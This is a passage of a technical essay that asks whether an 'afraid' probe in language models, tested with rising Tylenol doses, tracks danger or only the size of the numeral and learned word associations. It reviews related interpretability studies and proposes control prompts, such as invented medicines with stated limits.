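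Finally, researchers should compare the change across doses with the change from rewording the prompt. They could write ten versions of the Tylenol message, try every dose in each, and measure the slope of "afraid" separately for each version. If the slope is positive in all ten, the rise does not depend on one wording, but it could still be too small to be useful. If rewording moves the reading by 0.03 and going from 500 to 8,000 mg moves it by 0.01, a monitor cannot use one message's reading to distinguish an overdose from a change in wording.

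## Could the probe be responding to the number itself?

The simplest alternative to Anthropic's explanation is that the "afraid" reading follows the size of the number. If so, increasing a number in a prompt about a pleasant walk would raise the reading just as much. This would happen if the "afraid" direction overlapped with a direction the model uses to represent the size of numbers. Models do have such directions, so the overlap is a realistic possibility.

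### How a model represents a number

A model receives a number as tokens, and different models split numbers differently. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, tested 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000. Llama 3 had a single token for 25 of them, while Mistral 7B split every number into separate digits. Llama 3 groups digits in threes from the left, so "8000" becomes "800" and "0", while "8,000" becomes "8", a comma and "000". None of these tokens alone gives the number's size, so the model has to compute it by combining them.

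Researchers disagree about how language models represent numbers. As Cacioli recounts, Levy and Geva (2025) found a separate code for each digit of a number, with the ten possible digits arranged in a circle so that 9 lies next to 0. Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) found that the distance between two numbers depended on both how close their values were and how similar their strings of digits were. AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025) found that the spacing of numbers follows their logarithms, whereas Zhu and colleagues (2025) concluded that it follows their values directly.

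To compare these accounts, Cacioli put each number into five sentences such as "The number 70 is a quantity", averaged the activations, and measured the distance between every pair of numbers. If spacing is logarithmic, 10 is as far from 100 as 100 is from 1,000, whereas if it is linear, the second distance is ten times the first. In the best layers of Llama 3, logarithmic spacing explained 83 to 88 per cent of the variance in the distances, and linear spacing explained 14 to 32 per cent. The number of digits also explained 8 to 15 per cent of the variance, compared with 55 to 63 per cent for the logarithm of the number. Cacioli suggests that Zhu and colleagues found a linear code because a logarithmic curve is almost straight over a short range.

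The logarithmic pattern appeared in every layer in the upper half of both models, including the depth where Anthropic and Hong read their emotion directions. But Cacioli tested numbers only up to 1,000, and most of the Tylenol doses are larger.

Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, showed how easily a simple probe can read a number's size. They gave small open models pairs of numbers in different notations, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580, and recorded the activation h at the last token of each number. They then fitted a direction w and a constant b so that

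w·h + b ≈ log₂(number).

In the best layer of Mistral 7B, the probe explained more than 99.8 per cent of the variance on held-out numbers, with a median error of about 2.3 per cent. It did worse on numbers in real scientific papers, where the correlation between predicted and true logarithms was 0.71 (about half the variance) and the median error was 19 per cent. The researchers suggest that numbers play many roles in papers and that the model may represent these along different directions. Even with the artificial pairs, a probe trained on one notation did much worse on the other, explaining 56 per cent of the variance in one case and 34 per cent in the reverse. A model therefore probably has several directions for size, each suited to certain kinds of text.

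The activations also contained information about which number was larger that the models often failed to give in their answers. A linear classifier applied to activations at the end of the question picked out the larger number in 93.5 to 98.9 per cent of pairs, depending on the model. When Yuchi and colleagues asked the models, after one worked example, they answered correctly only 50 to 70 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Llama 3.1 8B, which Hong used for the reproduction, scored 55 per cent, against 95 per cent for its classifier. Llama 2 7B always chose the position that had held the answer in the worked example. The models made no mistakes when both numbers were in the same notation, and fine-tuning raised their average score from 57 to 92 per cent.

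This complicates the advice to ask the model about a dose before blaming the probe for a failure. A right answer shows that the model has the information, but the information may still be in its activations when it answers wrongly. Larger models have less of this problem. GPT-4.1, a 2025 model from OpenAI, answered 94 per cent of the questions correctly, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 can presumably convert grams to milligrams easily.

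### What an overlap with size would look like

Any direction that overlaps with a size direction would give a steadily changing reading, as in the straight-line example. Scherbakov and colleagues similarly warn that a large projection onto one of their own directions may come from a nearby or correlated direction.

If the probe is responding to a logarithmic code for the number, its reading should rise by the same amount each time the dose doubles. It should rise as much from 500 to 2,000 mg as from 2,000 to 8,000 mg, and half as much from 8,000 to 16,000 mg. Danger does not grow this way. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (2026), a test of models on questions about over-the-counter medicines, quotes the label of Extra Strength Tylenol, which allows 1,000 mg every six hours and 3,000 mg in 24 hours. A single dose of 2,000 mg exceeds the six-hour limit but not the daily limit, while 8,000 mg is nearly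 three times the daily limit. A probe that tracks danger should therefore show most of its rise above 2,000 mg. The shape of the curve is weak evidence, though, because the number code is only roughly logarithmic and nobody knows exactly how a fear reading should grow with danger.

Size is also not the only property of the numeral that changes with the dose.

| Feature of the numeral | 500 mg | 2,000 mg | 8,000 mg | 16,000 mg |
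|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm (base 10) | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 4.2 |
| Digits | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Zeros at the end | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Llama 3 tokens, if written without a comma | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| First digit | 5 | 2 | 8 | 1 |

Only the first digit goes up and down across the four doses. A probe reading that depended only on the number of digits would still have a rank correlation of 0.95 with the doses.

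Larger numbers are also rarer. Cacioli counted about six million whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 in web documents and found that the frequency of a number n falls roughly as n^−0.77. If the same rule held for larger numbers, 16,000 would appear about 15 times less often than 500. Rarity is hard to separate from size in a series of round doses, but changing 8,000 mg to 7,993 mg would help, because the dose stays almost the same while the numeral becomes much less common. A noticeable change in the probe's reading would then be due to the numeral rather than the danger of the dose.

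In an open model, researchers can also measure how much the "afraid" direction overlaps with a direction for numerical size. They would fit the size direction to the final activations of harmless prompts that contain numbers, and calculate its cosine similarity with the "afraid" direction. Then they would subtract the overlapping part from the "afraid" direction, as in Anthropic's cleaning step, and repeat the Tylenol test. If the rise disappeared, that would be strong evidence that the probe was responding to the size of the number. If it remained, the result would be less conclusive, because a size direction fitted to one kind of text may miss the one that matters in a message about medicine.

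### What the existing results exclude

The doses that Scherbakov and colleagues chose rule out several of these features. Every numeral in their Tylenol prompts, from 1,000 to 9,000, has four digits and ends in three zeros, so the numeral's length cannot explain a rise over this range. A circular digit code cannot explain it on its own either. As the first digit goes from 1 to 9, it moves 8 × 36 = 288 degrees around the circle, and a projection of a point that moves that far must reverse direction at least once.

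The steps prompts use the same nine numerals as the Tylenol prompts, so the size of the number alone cannot explain why the response along the plotted directions rose with Tylenol but not with steps. These directions were chosen because they showed this pattern, but that choice does not fully explain the difference. If a larger numeral had changed the activations in the same way in both prompts, all 1,036 directions would have responded equally to both, and no selection of directions could have separated the two curves.

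The selection score was not very effective at excluding directions that respond only to the size of the number. The ibuprofen doses span a factor of 192 and the steps a factor of 9, so a direction that responded only to the logarithm of the numeral would still have a positive score. With such a direction, the steps curve in the plots would have risen together with the Tylenol curve. The steps curves are level, which is good evidence that the three models' activations respond to something about the medicine prompts besides the numerals, though the fear direction itself may not.

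The steps prompt has another weakness. The number can affect a reading at the final token only if attention has carried it there. A model needs the dose to give advice on Tylenol, but it hardly needs the step count to encourage someone to keep walking. The curve may be flat because the count never reached that token. A probe for the size of the number at the final token would show whether it did.

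Templates in which a larger number is better news, such as the one about how long a water supply will last, avoid this problem if the number matters to the reply. Neither of the two templates Hong describes is like this, but some of the other four may be. The age template could be one, depending on its wording, since a death at 90 is usually less distressing than one at 19.

If each reading followed only the number's size, the maximum count of correct signs Hong could have found would depend on how many of the six templates are reversed in this way.

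| Templates where a larger number is worse | Templates where it is better | Most correct signs from size alone |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 24 |
| 5 | 1 | 20 |
| 4 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 3 | 12 |

If at least two of Hong's templates are reversed and at least two are not, size alone can account for at least three fewer signs than the 19 that Hong found. Anyone with Hong's six prompts and 24 signs could check this in a few minutes.

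A probe could also respond to both size and danger. Suppose each doubling of the number changes the "afraid" reading by a because of size and by b because of danger. If danger changes equally fast in the two templates, the slope is a + b where a larger number is worse and a − b where it is better. If the measured slopes are 0.03 and −0.01, a is their average, 0.01, and b is half their difference, 0.02. If they are 0.03 and 0.01, the reading rises in both templates, but b is still 0.01. So when the reading doesn't reverse, the effect of size is at least as large as that of danger, but danger may still have an effect.

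### Three sets of prompts that would decide

Three changes to the Tylenol prompt would separate the remaining explanations: changing the unit, using the same numerals in a harmless setting, and replacing the digits with words. The table also includes a probe that responds to the physical amount, whatever the substance.

| Comparison | Form of the numeral | Size of the numeral | Physical amount | Danger |
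|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 mg and 16 g of Tylenol | Different readings | Much higher for 16,000 mg | Same reading | Same reading |
| Tylenol and a harmless use, with the same numbers of milligrams | Same curve | Same curve | Same curve | Rise for Tylenol only |
| "16,000 mg" and "sixteen thousand mg" of Tylenol | Different readings | Same reading | Same reading | Same reading |

#### Milligrams and grams

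If the probe's reading depends on the logarithm of the numeral, changing the units should change the reading a lot. Replacing 16,000 mg with 16 g divides the numeral by 1,000, a drop of 3 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, while the whole range from 500 to 16,000 mg covers only 1.5. The reading should therefore fall by about twice as much as it rose over the entire dose curve. It should fall almost as far if the dose is written as 32 Extra Strength caplets, each containing 500 mg. Even a small effect of the numeral's size should be visible in these comparisons.

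Models may find this conversion difficult. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked seven open models which of two quantities was larger, for example 110 cm or 1.2 m. The correct answer depends on

margin = log(number 1) − log(number 2) + log(unit 1) − log(unit 2).

For 110 cm and 1.2 m, with base-10 logarithms and metres as the basic unit, the margin is 2.04 − 0.08 − 2 − 0 = −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly longer. The models answered well when the margin was far from zero and much worse when it was close.

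Sasaki and colleagues then tried to predict how strongly a small Qwen model preferred each answer when comparing metric lengths. The true margin between the lengths explained 69 per cent of the variance in its preferences over all pairs, but only 2 per cent when the two lengths were within a factor of about 1.6 of each other. A much cruder predictor, based only on which number and which unit were larger, explained 82 per cent over all pairs and 76 per cent for the close ones. When the lengths were close, the model's preference evidently followed these two cues much more than the actual lengths.

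16,000 mg and 16 g are the same dose, so the margin is zero, and the larger number in one should offset the larger unit in the other. A model that weighs the number and the unit separately could still produce slightly different "afraid" readings for the two, so a small difference would not necessarily mean that the probe ignores the dose. If the probe were responding to the size of the number, the difference should be very large.

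Equal readings would not prove that the model had combined the number and the unit in any complicated way. Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition:

log(16,000 × 0.001) = 4.2 − 3 = 1.2 = log(16) + 0.

A probe that only added one contribution from the numeral and another from the unit could therefore pass. It would be responding to the amount of the substance rather than just the size of the numeral, but not to the danger. Separating amount from danger requires a setting where the amount is harmless.

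#### Harmless settings

Steps are a useful control, but a better one would keep the milligrams and ask a question that depends on the number, such as "My bread recipe uses {500 / 2,000 / 8,000 / 16,000} mg of salt. How many teaspoons is that?" Even the largest amount, 16 g, is normal for a large loaf. The probe's output should therefore stay level if it tracks danger, but rise as it does for Tylenol if it responds to the size of the numeral or the amount of the substance.

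Researchers could also keep the Tylenol dose fixed and vary an irrelevant number: "I walked {500 / 16,000} steps today and just took 500 mg of Tylenol." The dose is safe in both versions, so a large change in the "afraid" reading would suggest that the probe responds to numbers anywhere in the prompt. This is plausible in small models, since irrelevant numbers affect their answers. Sun, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness*, added unrelated sentences to school mathematics problems. Adding one sentence with a number lowered the accuracy of Llama 3 8B from 70.0 to 61.6 per cent and that of OpenAI's o3 from 97.4 to 95.7 per cent. Sentences without numbers did much less harm to most models. However, the sentences with numbers came from other mathematics problems, while those without were general statements of fact, so the ones with numbers may have been more distracting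 because they looked more like part of the problem.

If the probe responds differently to the same numbers for Tylenol and salt, the size of the number can't be the whole explanation. The difference could still come from a learned association between large doses of Tylenol and accounts of overdoses.

#### Digits and words

The doses in the table of features become the words "five hundred", "two thousand", "eight thousand" and "sixteen thousand". Each has two words and no digits, so the length of the written number hardly changes with the dose. If the "afraid" reading still rises as before, digit count and trailing zeros cannot explain the rise.

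Small models may be able to distinguish such doses by size. Cacioli asked models to compare quantities written in different forms, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". Llama 3 could tell two quantities apart once they differed by about 20 per cent, and each dose in the Tylenol series is at least twice the one before. Mistral 7B did not show a comparable threshold, so a flat curve in that model might only mean that it had failed to interpret the words.

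If the probe's reading also rose when the numbers were written as words, the probe could still be responding to size, because "sixteen thousand" is a larger number than "five hundred" in any notation. A flat reading would be harder to interpret. It could mean that the original reading depended on the digits, but Yuchi and colleagues found that a size probe trained on one notation can fail on another. A probe that overlapped with the size direction for digits could therefore stop responding when the numbers were written as words, even if the original rise was caused by size and not by the look of the numeral.

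## Could word associations learned from text produce the same curve?

Large doses of medicine and frightening words often appear together in the text a language model learns from. Reports of overdoses mention the drug, a large number of milligrams, and words such as "hospital", "liver" and "emergency". If the model has learned these associations, "8,000 mg" and "Tylenol" together could raise the "afraid" reading even if nothing in the model compares the dose with a safe amount. Word associations could also explain why some readings rise with amounts of medicine but not with steps, since people who write about walking 9,000 steps rarely mention hospitals. The size of the number could not explain that difference.

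### How an association could follow the dose

One can measure how strongly a cue is associated with a word by comparing two frequencies:

association = log(share of passages with the cue that contain the word / share of all passages that contain the word).

Suppose "emergency" appears in 1 per cent of all passages, 3 per cent of those that mention Tylenol, 1 per cent of those that mention 8,000 of anything, and 60 per cent of those that mention 8,000 mg of Tylenol. With natural logarithms, the association of "emergency" is 1.1 with the drug, 0 with the number, and 4.1 with the combination, so almost all of the alarm comes from the combination.

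A fixed template does not rule out word associations as the explanation. It keeps the other words from changing the probe's reading on their own, but each new dose still forms a new combination with those words.

Associations with combinations of words and numbers can also explain why a probe's readings rise with the number in one template and fall in another. In "My neighbour died at the age of {19 / 90}", the smaller number is more distressing. News reports of deaths at 19 tend to mention accidents, and obituaries of people who died at 90 often include the word "peacefully". A probe that responded to such combinations would read lower as the age increased and higher as the Tylenol dose increased. This reversal therefore rules out a probe that adds up separate contributions from each word and number, but not one that responds to familiar phrases.

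The curves that Scherbakov and colleagues plotted rose over Tylenol doses up to 9,000 mg and amounts of cough syrup up to 900 ml, which can't be common in text. In the crudest version of the account, the reading depends on memorised pairs of dose and drug, so it should peak around Tylenol's daily limit of 4,000 mg or jump about instead of rising steadily. Warnings repeat that limit, while few texts mention 7,000 mg. Although Scherbakov and colleagues chose the directions because these responded to medicines, the curves suggest that the models can at least extend an association from common doses to rare ones.

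Researchers can count word associations directly when a model's training text is public. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) counted associations between years and verb tenses in the text used to train OLMo 2, an open family of models. Two of the models predicted tenses for different years, and their predictions were closer to those counts than random baselines were. Counting alarming words near each dose of Tylenol would show whether the association curve has the same shape as the probe's. Anthropic does not publish Claude's training text, so outsiders cannot make this comparison for Claude.

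### What averaged word vectors can decode

*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) measured how much of the published evidence from probes could be reproduced using word associations. Barenholtz replaced language model activations with static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed list of 300 numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. "Sharp" therefore has the same numbers in "a sharp pain" as in "a sharp suit". To represent a text, Barenholtz averaged the lists for its words, ignoring their order.

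One of the four cases was Anthropic's emotion directions. Anthropic has not released its stories, so Barenholtz used 709 stories about 12 emotions that a small Qwen model had written from the same prompt, which forbids the emotion's name and its synonyms. Directions built from averaged word vectors assigned 41 to 51 per cent of stories on new topics to the right emotion, compared with 8 per cent for guessing. Directions built only from the vector for each emotion's name were right for 28 to 33 per cent. The stories evidently still contain many words associated with the emotion, even without its name or synonyms.

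Barenholtz found the same in human writing. In a collection of Reddit comments labelled with 27 emotions, removing every comment that contained an emotion word or synonym lowered the AUC only slightly, from 0.79–0.82 to 0.78–0.81. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen example of the category scores higher than a randomly chosen non-example, so 0.5 is chance.

A language model's layers add some information about emotion to what its word embeddings already hold. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe for ten emotions was right 63.6 per cent of the time at layer 11 and 54.5 per cent of the time on the model's static token embeddings. A classifier that used only weighted word counts scored 54.6 per cent. About five-sixths of the probe's improvement over chance was therefore available before the first layer. Assigning each text to the emotion with the nearest average activation,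 the method most like Anthropic's, scored only 52.1 per cent.

These associations need not involve particular English words. When Scherbakov and colleagues built the directions from stories in four of their five languages, the directions still separated stories in the fifth with a median AUC of at least 0.997. This rules out a simple list of words as the explanation, but a model could produce the same result by representing words and their translations similarly.

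#### Places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes for place and time on Llama 2's activations for the names of places and historical figures. They took the results as evidence that the model represents the world rather than a large collection of superficial statistics. Barenholtz reran the analysis with static word vectors.

| Representation | Variance explained in coordinates | Variance explained in year of death |
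|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors | 50–59% | 42–57% |
| Llama 2 models | 88–91% | 79–84% |

In the word vectors, names of places further east were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and names of places further west were closer to "ucla" and "purdue", both American universities. Such links are enough to put many places in roughly the right part of the world, even though the vectors contain no map.

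Llama 2 did much better, but mostly because it was better at identifying the right country or century. Within a century, neither Llama 2 nor the word vectors could usefully rank people by year of death. Within countries, predictions from Llama 2's smallest version had a correlation of 0.35 with true latitude, compared with 0.06 for one set of word vectors. Barenholtz also tried static vectors that each stood for one Wikipedia article, so that people or places with the same name no longer shared a vector. These explained 80 per cent of the variance in year of death, about as much as the same Llama 2 model did on the same people. For places, they explained 79 per cent, about ten points less than Llama 2.

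For doses, the equivalent of a country or century might be "ordinary" or "overdose". A probe could separate these two groups using the words that surround them, without representing how dangerous each dose is. The order of the readings for 8,000 and 16,000 mg, both overdoses, is therefore more informative than the difference between the readings for 500 and 8,000 mg.

Barenholtz also removed the part of Llama 2's activations that could be predicted from the word vectors. This part accounted for at most a third of the variance in the activations, but without it a new probe could explain 27 to 39 per cent of the variance in coordinates, down from 88 per cent. Removing the same share of variance along random directions had almost no effect. The probes evidently relied heavily on information that the word vectors also contain.

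Barenholtz concludes that accurate decoding cannot show that language models have a model of the world, but does not conclude that they lack one. Testing on new items does not settle the question either, because word vectors also pass that test, so Barenholtz also left whole groups out of training. When Barenholtz left out each continent in turn, every representation did worse on the missing continent than guessing the average coordinates. When Barenholtz left out whole periods, predictions from Llama 2 still explained 19 per cent of the variance in year of death, while those from the word vectors did worse than guessing the average. This is modest evidence that Llama 2 has something beyond the associations in those vectors.

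#### Why the baseline stops short of the numerical test

Barenholtz notes that averaged word vectors cannot test the scenarios in which Anthropic varied a single quantity, and says that these scenarios and steering are the most likely to provide evidence about the model itself. An averaged vector adds up a separate contribution from each word, so replacing 500 with 8,000 has the same effect in any two sentences of equal length. It could therefore produce a rising curve for Tylenol by accident, but not both that curve and a flat one for steps. To produce both, a model has to combine the number with other words, but it could do this by recognising familiar combinations, which averaged vectors cannot represent.

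### The pain direction and its rerun

The most direct argument about word associations concerns pain rather than fear. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) built a pain direction in 25 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Their main set has 200 short first-person sentences, each followed by "I feel:". Half describe pain, including grief and humiliation. The other half are controls that each share something with pain: fear, other negative emotions, bad events, harmless bodily sensations, and neutral statements. The direction is the average for pain minus the average for the controls, cleaned much as Anthropic's was. Four more sets of controls cover intense positive experiences (arousal), everyday statements, sadness, and injuries that cause no pain.

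The direction separated new pain sentences from controls with an AUC of 0.91 to 1.00, depending on the model. Barenholtz then applied the same method to averaged word vectors and got 0.85 to 0.88. An independent review had reached only 0.73 by counting keywords and concluded that the separation was not lexical. The word vectors close about half the gap between keyword counts and language models, so a probe can beat a keyword baseline using only word associations.

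The controls vary in how much they exclude.

The pain and fear directions seemed largely separate, with an average cosine similarity of only 0.12, but the controls subtracted from pain included the fear sentences, which pushes the two directions apart. When Tagliabue and colleagues subtracted only neutral sentences from both, the similarity rose to 0.58. Barenholtz found a similar rise with word vectors, from about zero to between 0.54 and 0.61.

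Word vectors only weakly separated pain from intense positive experiences, with an AUC of 0.66 to 0.71. Tagliabue and colleagues report that the directions in all 25 language models separated the two. The arousal control is therefore evidence of something beyond averaged word associations.

All the language models gave lower readings for painless injuries than for painful ones, and so did the word vectors. Models that track pain rather than injury should show this difference, but word choice alone can also produce it, because a sentence that rules out pain contains different words from one that describes it.

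The result for painless injuries is a reason to be cautious about numerical tests. Adding "spread over eight days, as my doctor advised" to a Tylenol prompt makes the dose safe, but the words "doctor" and "advised" could also lower the "afraid" reading even if the model doesn't calculate the daily dose.

#### The reply

Tagliabue and colleagues report a rerun of their own in the October 2026 version of their work and thank Barenholtz for inspiring it. They also found that static vectors separate pain from controls, with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.88. They argue that this only requires telling two groups of sentences apart, and that the vectors should also reproduce the pain direction's other properties.

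| Test | Language models | Four sets of word vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity between pain directions from templated and natural sentences | 0.61 | 0.14 to 0.30 |
| Reading for harm to the model minus reading for a user's suffering | 1.03 | −0.44 to 0.30 |
| Reading for first-person pain | 0.84 | 0.68 to 0.73 |
| Reading for third-person pain | −0.07 | 0.29 to 1.15 |

Readings are in standard deviations. The readings for harm and suffering come from 420 short conversations in which a user mistreats the model, describes their own suffering, or talks about something neutral. In the language models, readings along the pain direction were high when the user mistreated the model and low when the user described their own suffering. Word vectors showed a much smaller gap, or a reversed one, because both kinds of conversation use similar vocabulary.

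Tagliabue and colleagues also rewrote 60 conversations so that users insulted themselves, changing "You're an idiot" to "I'm an idiot". Most of the words stayed the same, but the pain reading rose only about half as far above its level in neutral conversations. It was lower than with the original insults in 22 to 24 of the 25 models, depending on the type of insult. Readings for fear and negative emotion fell much less. The researchers point out that users who berate themselves may also sound as though they are suffering, which by itself lowers the pain reading.

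They conclude that statistical correlations between words cannot account for these properties, but they have ruled out only averages of static vectors, which ignore word order and context. A language model can also learn that "you're an idiot" and "I'm an idiot" lead to different continuations. Still, a probe that changes this much when "you're" becomes "I'm" cannot be responding only to "idiot". The rewritten insults resemble a numerical template because they keep most of the wording and change a detail that the meaning depends on.

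### Pleasantness before the first layer, intensity later

Hollowell applied a similar baseline to Gemma 2 27B by averaging the model's token embeddings in each story, before any layer had altered them, and then building the emotion directions as usual. Hollowell then compared the main axes along which these directions vary with human ratings of valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal.

| Correlation with human ratings | Token embeddings | Layer 31 |
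|---|---|---|
| Valence | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Valence, without cleaning | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Arousal | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Arousal, without cleaning | 0.28 | 0.62 |

The valence result favours the association account, because much of the distinction between pleasant and unpleasant emotions can be recovered from the individual words in a story, before attention has combined any of them. At this stage, the directions for "afraid" and "scared" already had a cosine similarity of 0.96, and the overall pattern of similarities among the emotions had a correlation of 0.88 with the pattern at layer 31.

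The arousal result suggests the opposite, and Hollowell concludes that the network must construct its own representation of arousal. That conclusion may be too strong, because the table gives only the correlation with the second main axis, and in Gemma's early layers arousal lies mostly along other axes. Hollowell also cites earlier studies that recovered human ratings of emotion from static word vectors, although only valence was among the leading axes. The layers may therefore make existing information about arousal more prominent instead of creating it.

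Other evidence suggests that intensity depends more on context. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B's activations for 44,728 single English words with human ratings. The correlation was 0.71 for valence but only 0.23 for arousal. A word such as "tablet" has no fixed intensity, because it can occur in an account of a headache or of an overdose.

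Fear is less pleasant and more intense than calm. If Claude resembles Gemma, the part of the "afraid" direction that reflects unpleasantness could owe a lot to vocabulary, while the part that reflects intensity probably depends more on what the layers compute from context. No one has linked either part to the dose, because the baseline averages whole stories. Researchers could test for a link by applying the embedding-layer directions to the Tylenol prompts. Any rise there would come from the numerals' own embeddings, so the same numerals would have to produce an equal rise in prompts about steps.

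### Shared wording and the words of the reply

Wording still affects activations well beyond the embedding layer. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, gave models sets of three texts: an original, a paraphrase in different words, and a text that shared most of the original's words but meant something else. A model passed if its activations for the original and the paraphrase were closer to each other than either was to the third text. Models failed at every depth, though less often in later layers. They failed most often around the middle, a little before the depth at which Anthropic read its directions.

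Even models trained to measure similarity of meaning had trouble when only an attribute, such as colour or size, or a relation between two objects had changed. They did almost perfectly when the name of a person or thing had changed. Changing a dose, or "minutes" to "days", is more like changing an attribute, so it may have little effect on an activation even when it reverses what the user needs to do.

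However, Rizwan and colleagues compared whole activations, while a probe measures only one direction. The activations (10, 0, 1) and (10, 0, 2) have a cosine similarity of 0.995, yet a probe that uses only the third number gives the second activation twice the value of the first. A probe can therefore track the dose well even if wording strongly influences the activation overall. That influence mainly explains why readings for prompts from one template might differ by only a few hundredths. Rizwan and colleagues recommend testing interventions such as steering on prompts with similar wording but different meanings, and such prompts would suit tests of probes too.

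Words can also affect a reading through the reply that the model is about to write. Sun and colleagues use this idea, which they call lexical mediation, to explain why steering along valence and arousal changes how often a model refuses requests. Words typical of refusals, such as "can't" and "sorry", lie towards the unpleasant end of the valence axis, while words that often begin helpful replies, such as "Here", lie towards the pleasant end. Steering along these axes changes which opening words are likely, and the rest of the reply follows from them.

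To test this, Sun and colleagues froze the model's scores for 21 such words while it wrote. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 86.5 to 26 per cent, while freezing 21 random words made no difference. This shows that the words matter for refusing, but not that steering works through them, because the model was not being steered. Steering it towards low arousal with the words still frozen raised refusals by 18 points, to 44 per cent. The rise was only 3.5 points when the words were free to change, though refusals were already so high that there was little room for an increase. Some of steering's effect must therefore have come through another route, and the researchers do not claim that it works only through words.

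This matters for the Tylenol result because a reading taken just before the reply may partly reflect the reply. Sun and colleagues found that steering towards unpleasantness made words such as "warning" more prominent in the model's later layers. But even if the "afraid" reading rises because a warning is coming, the model must still distinguish 8,000 mg, which needs a warning, from 500 mg, which does not. Lexical mediation leaves open whether it does so by recognising a familiar phrase or by comparing the dose with a limit.

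### Can co-occurrence teach a graded meaning?

A defender of the probe can reply that, contrary to the association account, learned associations and meaning need not be rivals, because a model may learn what a dose means from the words that appear near it. A person who had only read about Tylenol could still learn from the words that appear near each dose that 8,000 mg is more dangerous than 4,000 mg.

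There is mathematical support for this reply in work by Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. They start from the observation that how often two months appear together in text depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. If P(i) is how often word i appears and P(i, j) is how often words i and j appear together, then

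P(i, j) = P(i) × P(j) × C(distance between i and j),

where C is the same function for every pair. They prove that a model that learns word vectors only from such counts will arrange the months in a circle. One can see why by giving month m the two coordinates cos(30m°) and sin(30m°). The dot product of months m and n is then cos(30(m − n)°), which depends only on the gap between them, and December comes out next to January. For historical years, which do not repeat, the same reasoning gives a curved line, and a linear probe can read the year from it. The researchers found these shapes both in simple word vectors and in large language models.

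When Karkada and colleagues deleted every sentence that mentioned two months together, the months still formed a circle in vectors of moderate length. They explain this by a hidden variable, the time of year, that also affects many other words. Words such as "snow" and "harvest" still carry information about which months are close together.

Danger could be a hidden variable of this kind for doses. Text about small amounts of Tylenol mentions headaches, text about larger amounts mentions nausea, and text about the largest amounts mentions liver failure. A model could use these gradual changes to place 7,000 mg between 6,000 and 8,000 mg even if no text had called 7,000 mg an overdose. The "afraid" reading would then rise smoothly and reflect how dangerous the doses are, even though the model had learned everything from co-occurrence.

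As they train, models may also learn more than how often things appear together. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) used child-directed speech with separate tokens for objects in the surroundings and for the words spoken about them. The researchers measured how much an object's presence helped the model predict the matching word, and compared this with how often the two had appeared together. The models relied on those frequencies early in training, but their later improvements no longer tracked them.

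Whether a probe tracks meaning therefore depends on whether its reading stays correct when the prompt describes a combination that the training text doesn't cover, regardless of where the model's knowledge came from. The theory of Karkada and colleagues doesn't imply that the reading will stay correct, because it describes how vectors for known words are arranged, not how a model combines a dose with a limit it has just read.

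### Observations that would still separate the two

Barenholtz suggests tests in which the property being tested conflicts with the words used, such as a place whose described location differs from what its name suggests. An equivalent test for doses would make the danger depend on information that appears only in the prompt.

Researchers can test the model on drugs it has not seen by inventing two medicines and stating the daily limit of each. The user then reports taking 500, 2,000, 8,000 or 16,000 mg.

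| Stated daily limit | 500 mg | 2,000 mg | 8,000 mg | 16,000 mg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 mg | Half the limit | Twice | 8 times | 16 times |
| 100,000 mg | 0.5% of the limit | 2% | 8% | 16% |

No text links either invented name to an overdose at any of these doses. If the "afraid" reading depends on having seen the drug and dose together, it should stay level for both medicines. If the model has learned a broader association between swallowing medicine and large milligram numbers, the reading should rise for both. The reading should rise for the first medicine and stay nearly level for the second only if the probe follows the stated limit. The researchers should also swap the names between the two medicines, since an invented name can resemble a real drug's name.

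A prompt might use an invented unit and state a limit, as in "The label allows {3 / 300} velts a day, and I just took 30 velts." The user has taken ten times the limit in the first version and a tenth of it in the second. The amount taken is the same in both, and the larger number makes the situation safer. If the "afraid" reading fell as the limit rose, word associations with "velts" would be hard to use as an explanation. Associations with general phrases about limits might still help produce this pattern, but the model would have to compare the two numbers to use them correctly.

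**Facts that change the safe amount.** The limit can also depend on something else in the prompt. Suppose the label of an invented medicine allows 10 mg per kilogram of body weight, and the user has just given 500 mg to someone who weighs either 8 or 60 kg. The limit is 80 mg for the lighter person and 600 mg for the heavier one, so only the lighter person has had too much. An 8 kg patient is presumably a baby, which could make any prompt about medicine more alarming. To separate this from the effect of the dose, researchers can include a dose of 50 mg, which is safe for both, and calculate

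(reading for 500 mg − reading for 50 mg, at 8 kg) − (reading for 500 mg − reading for 50 mg, at 60 kg).

If the readings are 0.07 and 0.03 for the baby and 0.02 and 0.01 for the adult, the differences are 0.04 and 0.01, and the result is 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.03. This subtraction cancels any constant effect of mentioning a baby or of using the larger number, so the remainder depends on the combination of dose and weight. Because the medicine is invented, the model cannot have memorised which combinations are dangerous, though it may have learned in general that babies need smaller doses. That general knowledge would not help if another prompt reversed the rule, so that the invented medicine was safe for babies in large amounts but not for adults.

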